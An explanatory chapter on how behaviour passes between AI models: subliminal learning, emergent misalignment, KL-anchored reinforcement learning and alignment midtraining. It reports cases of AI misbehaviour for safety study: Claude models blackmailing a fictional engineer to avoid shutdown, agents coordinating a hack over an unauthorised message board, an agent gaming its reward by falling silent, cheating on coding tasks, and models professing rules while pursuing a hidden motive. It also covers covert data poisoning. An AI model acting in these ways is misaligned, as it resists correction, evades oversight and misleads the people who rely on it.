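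About 78% of the student's training steps pushed it very slightly towards reading digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, and the student still learned to match the spare outputs just as well. This remedy is precise but works only if developers already know which trait to remove. Kitkana and Arora also tried a penalty that kept the student close to its original behaviour early in training. The penalty requires no knowledge of the trait, but it reduced accuracy only to 49%.

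### What the numbers carry

Hadley and Gultepe conclude that accidental connections in the weights, which teacher and student share, account for much of the transfer of a trait. Another possible explanation is that meaningful associations carry the trait. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and a careful reader might spot this. To test this explanation, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The noise should have blurred meaningful associations and weakened the transfer, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

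Blank and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activity. Training on the teacher's lists gave the student a similar vector, and when the team cancelled it, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. For some animals, including raccoons and frogs, the vector never changed the model's stated preference, and those preferences did not transfer.

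This helps developers predict which traits will spread. Tang and colleagues found that the strength of the teacher's own preference predicts transfer about as well and is easier to measure. But they also trained some teachers on documents that praised an animal, and then trained new ones with the praise moved from the end of each document to the beginning. The new teachers' preference for the animal was about as strong, but their students picked up much less of it. Testing a teacher's behaviour therefore doesn't fully show what its students will learn.

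The lists may contain a statistical trace of the teacher's bias. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. Pythia students trained on these random lists acquired 40–92% of the original effect. Students in OLMo, another family of open models, acquired only 5–36%. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. An inspector could compare a teacher's frequencies with those of an unbiased copy, but could not tell from an excess of 417s that the teacher favored owls.

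### When teacher and student start differently

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested the simple precaution of not training a student on the output of a closely related model. Tang and colleagues have since shown that this precaution reduces transfer but does not eliminate it. They compared models that differed in their starting weights, in the order of their original training data, or in both. In each comparison, they counted the students that beat every control student and measured how far those students exceeded their own matched controls.

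| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely produce a share above about 5% in any row, so the effect between different models is real but usually small. The strongest cases in Pythia tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability. In OLMo, sharing the original training data helped transfer at least as much as sharing the starting weights did.

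Richer data can transmit more than numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between different families of models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that such transfer becomes possible when the teacher model's prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

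How readily a student picks up a trait also depends on how much it has already learned. In another of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote ordinary text, and training moved its prediction for each next word towards the teacher's. The team paired versions of the models saved at different points in their original training. Teachers saved after 2,000 steps passed their preference on to students saved much later. When the roles were reversed, the students saved after 2,000 steps picked up almost none of the later teachers' preference, even though it was stronger.

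The student wrote the text in that experiment and never mentioned the teacher's animal, so there was nothing from the teacher to filter out. Much of the signal was still fairly direct, because the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities. In a related test, removing those names from the comparison greatly weakened the transfer, but some remained when both models had the same origin.

### A fragile effect that is easy to miss

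Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as a side effect of *LoRA*, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they retrained all the weights. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* disputes this. It used the same Qwen model but adjusted the learning rate for each add-on size and trained on up to a million lists. The trait transferred at every size and when all the weights were retrained. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer in Pythia without LoRA. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, but full retraining seems to need far more data to produce it.

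How often the trait appears also depends on context. Nief and colleagues trained one set of wolf students with an opening instruction that identified them as Qwen. These students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same instruction, but in only 12.9% when it began with none. A developer who tested them without the instruction would have seen little sign of the trait.

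Even a test in the right context can miss a trait if it is run too early. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* describes one run in which the student almost never answered "cat" during its first thousand training steps, then suddenly began to. The probability it gave to "cat" had been rising steadily from the start, but the method of choosing words excluded unlikely ones. Testers who can read these probabilities can notice a trait much sooner than those who see only the answers.

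The fragility makes accidental transfer less likely, but no easier to foresee. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* warns that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training process will pass on, and that attackers could use the effect to corrupt a model through a public fine-tuning service without obvious signs in the data.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

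People can sometimes see exactly what is wrong with training examples and still not foresee what a model will learn from them. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society, which had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

Emergent misalignment differs from a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse such requests while its behaviour worsens in other areas. A developer who tested only for refusals could wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

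Researchers have produced the same effect in three families of models using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of insecure code. Even a LoRA add-on of the smallest possible size was enough to cause it, so the change inside the model can be quite simple. Training on harmless examples can also affect behavior beyond what the examples teach. Nief and colleagues mention models that learned outdated names for birds and sometimes took on the persona of someone from an earlier century.

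One plausible explanation is that the examples fit more than one lesson. Suppose fifty recordings show a canteen worker pushing broken glass under a cupboard. They fit both the rule "hide broken glass" and the broader rule "hide anything that would get you into trouble". Which rule a robot learns from them depends on its inductive bias, and a robot that learned the broader one might conceal a gas leak. This example is hypothetical, and the experiments described here all used language models.

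Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found evidence that the effects of narrow training depend on the starting model. From a model's internal activity as it read the test questions before this training, they could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. In one experiment they also varied the learning schedule to look for a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example. Other researchers are trying to limit what the model learns to the narrow task by penalising changes in the rest of its behaviour.

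### Checking more than the examples

Developers commonly remove examples with unwanted content from training data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this may not be enough to control which traits a student model inherits. Filtering is still useful for removing openly harmful examples, such as the insecure code. But the same lists of numbers can change one model's preferences and barely affect another's, so an inspector also needs to know which model will be trained on them.

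A robot that learns from a canteen worker is safe from the strongest form of subliminal learning, because a person and a neural network don't share starting weights. It can still copy useless habits or draw too broad a lesson. Subliminal learning is a greater risk in a fleet of robots built from one model. If engineers retrain new robots on the movements of an older one, teacher and student may have nearly the same starting weights, and hidden traits spread most easily under that condition. Using a different base model for the new robots should help, though they might also learn the skill less well.

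Agents can also influence one another without retraining, through messages that checks on training data would not cover. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Developers can check training more directly by comparing the finished student with a control that learned the same skill from a teacher without the suspected trait. They would have to run the comparison in the settings where the student will work, and look at the probabilities it assigns to possible answers as well as the answers it gives. They would also have to suspect the right trait, because asking about favourite animals would reveal a fondness for owls but not a willingness to deceive.

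## A learned policy as the starting point for further learning

A robot that copies a canteen worker perfectly will clear tables only as well as the worker does. To improve on the worker's performance, developers can train the robot first by behaviour cloning and then by reinforcement learning. The cloned policy then serves as an innate prior, which the new learning can revise. Anything else the robot picked up while copying, including traits acquired through subliminal learning, also carries over into reinforcement learning.

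Developers hope that such a robot will improve at the task and keep the worker's good habits. Starting from the clone doesn't guarantee this, because enough reinforcement learning can move a policy far from where it began. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the clone.

### The price of leaving the anchor

Let π₀(*a*) be the probability that the clone gives to action *a*, and π(*a*) the probability under the new policy. Training then maximises

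Σ π(*a*) *r*(*a*) − *β* Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how far the new policy has moved from the clone, and *β* is the price of each unit of movement. The best policy under this rule is

π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to get *r*(*a*) = *β* log[π\*(*a*)/π₀(*a*)] + *β* log *Z*, and put that in place of *r*(*a*) in the quantity being maximised. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

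*β* log *Z* − *β* Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*) / π\*(*a*)]

*Z* doesn't depend on the new policy. The remaining sum is the divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So the maximum comes at π = π\*.

Suppose the worker scrapes leftovers into a bin, and the clone has a 0.1% chance of tipping them on the floor instead. Tipping is quicker, so a carelessly designed reward scores it 1 point higher. With *β* at 1, the odds of tipping rise by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, and its probability becomes about 0.3%. With *β* at 0.1, the factor is *e*¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability becomes about 96%.

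| *β* | Odds multiplied by | New probability, starting from 1 in 1,000 | New probability, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Making an unwanted action rare in the clone gives only weak protection, because the prior multiplies the result while the reward acts through an exponential. An action a thousand times rarer can go from fairly unlikely to almost certain when *β* drops from 0.1 to 0.05. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving *β*, so a developer who rescales the rewards without adjusting *β* changes how strongly the clone constrains the new policy. Only an action with a prior probability of exactly zero is ruled out whatever the rewards and *β*.

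*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that the solution to RL with a KL penalty has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior multiplied by a weight for the evidence. The evidence here is a score that somebody wrote, rather than observations of the world as in ordinary learning, so a mistake in the score can override the prior as easily as accurate information can.

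### Diplomacy players who stay close to people

The method has worked well in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. All players move at once, and they need to cooperate with rivals to get far. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a network to imitate more than 150,000 human games and then used it to start reinforcement learning through self-play. Both the imitator and the self-play agent beat the popular rule-based programs. But *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that self-play made the agent stronger among other self-play agents and weaker against agents that imitated people. DORA, a later agent that learned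 without any human games, was superhuman at a two-player version but did badly in the full game unless it played with copies of itself. Starting DORA from a human imitator helped, but its play still drifted away from conventions that people could work with.

These failures happen because cooperation needs shared conventions, not because the agents lack skill. Self-play can settle on any of a vast number of conventions, and people use only a few of them. For example, an agent that learned to communicate by talking only to copies of itself would almost certainly not learn English.

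Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept the human imitator as an anchor throughout. On each turn, their agent plans by repeatedly updating its choice of moves, with

π(*a*) ∝ exp{[*Q*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*)] / (*κ* + *λ*)}

Here *τ* is the imitator's policy, *Q*(*a*) is the average value of move *a* so far, *λ* is the weight of the penalty for departing from human play, and *κ* shrinks as planning goes on. Once *κ* is close to zero, the formula becomes *τ*(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), which is the anchored solution with *λ* in place of *β*.

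The refined method uses a range of values for *λ* instead of one. While planning, the agent assumes that the other players have various values of *λ*, some high enough to keep them close to ordinary human play. It then chooses its own move with a low *λ*, which gives it more freedom to depart from human play in order to win.

Two versions of the agent, called Diplodocus, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the best average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo, a rating system used in chess.

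"Worked" here means that the agents scored well in games with people. The score was a reliable measure of what the researchers wanted, which was to win at Diplomacy, and the anchor was meant to keep the agents' play compatible with other players'. In the canteen, the anchor would have to prevent harm while the agent pursued a faulty reward, which these experiments did not test.

### An anchor made of guesses

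Developers of language models use the same penalty to keep a model close to a network that predicts human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that this penalty can allow behavior that the people who wrote the text would never engage in.

Cloning keeps the clone's policy close to the worker's, in the sense that the clone gives a reasonable probability to whatever the worker does. The penalty keeps the improved robot's policy close to the clone's, but that doesn't guarantee it is close to the worker's. Suppose the worker would never tip leftovers on the floor, so the true probability is zero. The clone has seen a finite number of clearings, which can't rule out tipping, so it gives tipping a probability of 0.001. A robot that tips leftovers at one table in a thousand then incurs no penalty, because its distance from the clone is zero, even though its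 distance from the worker is infinite and the clone's 0.001 reflects only a lack of data.

More demonstrations help with tables, but the clone will always meet situations that no demonstration covered. Cohen and colleagues prove that these are where the anchor is weakest. Their proof concerns an idealised imitator, which considers every demonstrator that a computer program could describe and gives more weight to shorter programs:

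1. Take any candidate for the worker, and any simple event that has never happened, such as the canteen's first power cut.
2. Construct a twin who behaves identically until the power cut and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
3. The twin's program is longer than the candidate's, but only by the length needed to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans. Call the difference Δ bits.
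4. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the candidate's weight. No demonstration includes a power cut, so none can lower the twin's weight relative to the candidate's.
5. A robot that waits for the power cut and then acts like the twin pays for the switch once, at most about Δ bits. After that, almost everything it does looks to the imitator like what the twin would do, and costs nothing more.

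If Δ were 30, the twin would have about a billionth of the candidate's weight. Even so, the total divergence would be 21 *nats* (the unit used with natural logarithms), however long the robot continued afterwards. Extra demonstrations hardly change this. They use up the simplest new events, so the next one takes slightly longer to describe, but the length of that description eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

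The theorem shows that such a policy exists within a modest budget. It doesn't show that training would find it, and no real network is the ideal imitator that the proof assumes. The theorem is persuasive because it relies on an assumption many people already make, that good learners take seriously simple explanations such as "Maximise the reward from now on".

Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that with one common alternative, total variation distance, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the anchor copies the trusted person perfectly. The KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the anchor gives zero probability.

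### A teacher who stops talking

In a practical test, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, to write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They then trained the teacher by reinforcement learning, with the original Mixtral as the anchor. A separate network scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward.

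They first tried a fixed penalty for departing from the anchor, as developers usually do, but couldn't find one that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so kept the agent from learning at all. The table of tipping probabilities shows how this can happen, since a small change in *β* can take an action from rare to almost certain. They then set a strict limit instead, allowing the agent to depart from the anchor by 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a language model handles.

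With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. Its empty messages tended to draw empty replies, which the scoring network rated as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original Mixtral also gave silence a high probability, because it continues whatever pattern it finds, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it had too few to change the spacing or ensure empty replies, but it still used nearly all of them to fall silent and partly succeeded.

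A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a 1-in-22,000 event certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student apologising for the interruption. The trained teacher therefore probably differed more from real teachers than from the model that predicts them, as Cohen and colleagues expected from the theory. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's better than the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

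Compared with shorter conversations under the same total KL budget, longer ones had silences about as often in the 10-nat case and more often in the 20-nat case, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. A developer who monitors that average could see it fall while the behaviour gets worse.

The experiment was small, with three agents at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because it had learned too little. The resulting behavior, silence, was rude rather than dangerous. Silence is also simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment supports only the part of the theory that says an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern and stay there with little further divergence from the imitator's predictions.

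Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring the agent instead to the cautious imitator, which keeps several models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. They describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". If one credible model of the worker never tips leftovers on the floor, the anchor gives tipping a probability of zero, and no reward can make the robot do it. As long as the true model is among those kept, this anchor restrains the robot at least as tightly as the worker's own policy would.

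One drawback is that the robot will sometimes have no permitted action and must ask for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Training several networks and taking the lowest probability is an obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the networks might all miss the same possibility. An agent that stays this close to human behavior would also be unable to do some of what a more capable machine could do.

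### Is pretraining like being born with something?

Language models start with *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict vast amounts of text. *Post-training* then teaches it to behave as an assistant, through example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. Between the two, some developers add *midtraining*, a shorter period of prediction on selected documents. Pretraining is somewhat like an animal's innate endowment, and post-training is like the learning it does during its lifetime. Both pretraining and innate endowment come first, determine what is easy to learn later, and supply behaviour for situations that later learning never covers.

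Pretraining gives a model a prior, but not instincts or drives like an animal's. An animal's drives keep producing reward throughout its life, and it cannot unlearn its reflexes. Pretraining only sets the weights of a network, and post-training adjusts those same weights.

The proportions of initial information to later learning are also reversed. A human genome holds very little information compared with a lifetime of experience, whereas a model gets most of its data before post-training. In a typical experiment described below, models were trained on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in its main stage. What a model learns before post-training also doesn't pass through a bottleneck that might remove accidental features of the data.

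A language model's starting point also includes culture. Unlike a chick, which inherits no descriptions of its own kind, the model learns from science fiction, news reports and safety research about how AI systems behave. Developers can read these texts, add to them and train the model again, whereas evolution involves no such deliberate revision.

### Stories about well-behaved machines

If a model learns from text how AI systems behave, stories about treacherous AI systems might help make it treacherous. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and changing only the text about AI in their training data.

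The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most material about AI, along with unflattering references to other intelligent non-humans. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These were news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems facing a serious choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

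The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles, and the team had written documents about situations resembling them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

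| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a far larger effect than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has never read about AI in a difficult position has not learned what a good choice would look like. The added documents often described the AI considering the harmful option before rejecting it.

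Random answers would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is weak evidence that it tended to misbehave. It may have had no consistent tendency either way. The good documents gave it one, and the improvement on textbook questions shows that it had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. After this training, the ordinary model still chose badly on 34% of article questions when given an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9% for the model that had read about well-behaved AI. However, the model that had read about badly behaved AI also chose better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the idea that a model simply becomes what it reads about. Reading bad examples may make bad behaviour easier to recognise and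 remove in later training.

The timing of the good documents made a fairly small difference. A model trained on them only in the final billion tokens chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on them from the start. Developers could therefore try the method on a model they already have. The method lowered average scores across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

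The models were small and answered two-option questions, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The good documents also did not protect models from emergent misalignment when they were later trained on something narrow and harmful.

### Springing back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that pretrained behaviour is generally hard to remove, which would make its survival through post-training less surprising. They compare a model to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. When the chain is pulled, the stiff spring, which represents the large pretraining dataset, stretches much less than the weak one, which represents the small alignment dataset. In their theory, further training disturbs a model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used a thousand times as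 much data as alignment, a little unrelated training would degrade the model's fit to the alignment data about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

They looked for two effects. The first, *resistance*, means that a model is harder to move away from its pretrained behaviour than back towards it. They fine-tuned models in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards). Training error was lower backwards in every comparison, for three models and three datasets, but the size of the difference varied widely. For one Llama 2 model, the error was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards on general instructions, but 0.1719 and 0.1721 in one comparison on truthful answers. Earlier copies' answers may also be more predictable, which would lower the backwards error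 even if models had no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour.

*Rebound* is more worrying for safety. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer, but a small number of unsafe answers made them worse faster, and they could end up less safe than models trained on fewer safe answers. The decline then levelled off, which the team interprets as the model returning to its state after pretraining. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion weights, so it's uncertain how far the trend continues.

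The spring analogy suggests instilling good values during pretraining, the stiff spring, because the model would then tend to return to them after later training disturbed it. But supervisors also use later training to correct models, and the same tendency will make a model revert after a correction.

### Values added midway

Pretraining a large model again for each new idea is expensive, so most recent work adds documents in midtraining instead. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on discussions of the written specification for the models' behaviour. Two models that later went through identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. The documents acted as a prior by affecting how the models interpreted the later examples.

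Anthropic has applied a similar method to its Claude models, which in an earlier test had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. On an unfamiliar task, the models seem to have fallen back on what their pretraining suggested an AI in a dramatic story would do. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is one sign of this.

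Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Including reasons as well as examples also seemed to help. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 cases of an AI declining similar temptations, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the answers also explained the ethics of the choice.

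The benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the tasks were chosen to make the model less harmful, so the later training pushed in the same direction as the prior. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would protect a model whose later rewards encouraged cheating.

The results were more discouraging when the later training was not meant to make the model safe. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On questions like those in the original experiment, models trained on documents about good AI still did better than models trained on documents about bad AI, but by a smaller margin. In more realistic conversations the two did about equally well, and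 both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. In tasks where the model had to act, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in them is good or bad.

Good behaviour can also come from later learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the subjects used in training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. A developer who can improve behaviour this way has less need for a perfect starting point.

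Midtraining can also restrict what a model learns from later training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that midtraining on suitable documents can greatly reduce emergent misalignment while still letting the model learn the useful parts of its later training. But the misbehaviour can return sharply when the prompt contains a cue, such as a statement that the model is in a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

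Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of how firmly such priors hold, reported in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter, which shares out the work fairly and never mentions cost, and others on text about clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. All the models then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the fair choice of crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives.

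When the team offered choices in which the motives conflicted, the models followed what they had read. The charter readers chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the profit readers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. After the team changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite motive, the charter readers chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, and the profit readers chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

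A Bayesian learner would do something similar. Suppose a model that has read about the charter considers it nine times as likely as profit to be the purpose of the job. Examples that fit both motives equally well leave the odds at 9 to 1, even if there are eight thousand of them. One example that profit explains ten times better changes the odds to 9 to 10. The 164 examples were only 2% of the data, but they were the only ones that favoured one motive over the other. Real training data probably contain some examples that favour the wrong motive, and these can override a prior if no examples favour the right one.

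The charter also had rules that the job examples never illustrated. When every example favoured the charter, giving the models documents about those rules beforehand raised compliance with them from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents only described the rules and didn't demonstrate them. This is a problem for using descriptions to teach good conduct in situations too rare or too dangerous to demonstrate.

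Replacing the examples with reinforcement learning further weakened the effect of the reading. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a simple invented world, and they expect leading companies to have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

Because these priors are easy to override, a supervisor who discovers that a model has learned the wrong motive may need only a few well-chosen examples to change it. But the supervisor has to discover the motive first, and asking the model won't help much. After the 164 examples, the charter readers still knew the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before, but they chose the cheapest crew most of the time.
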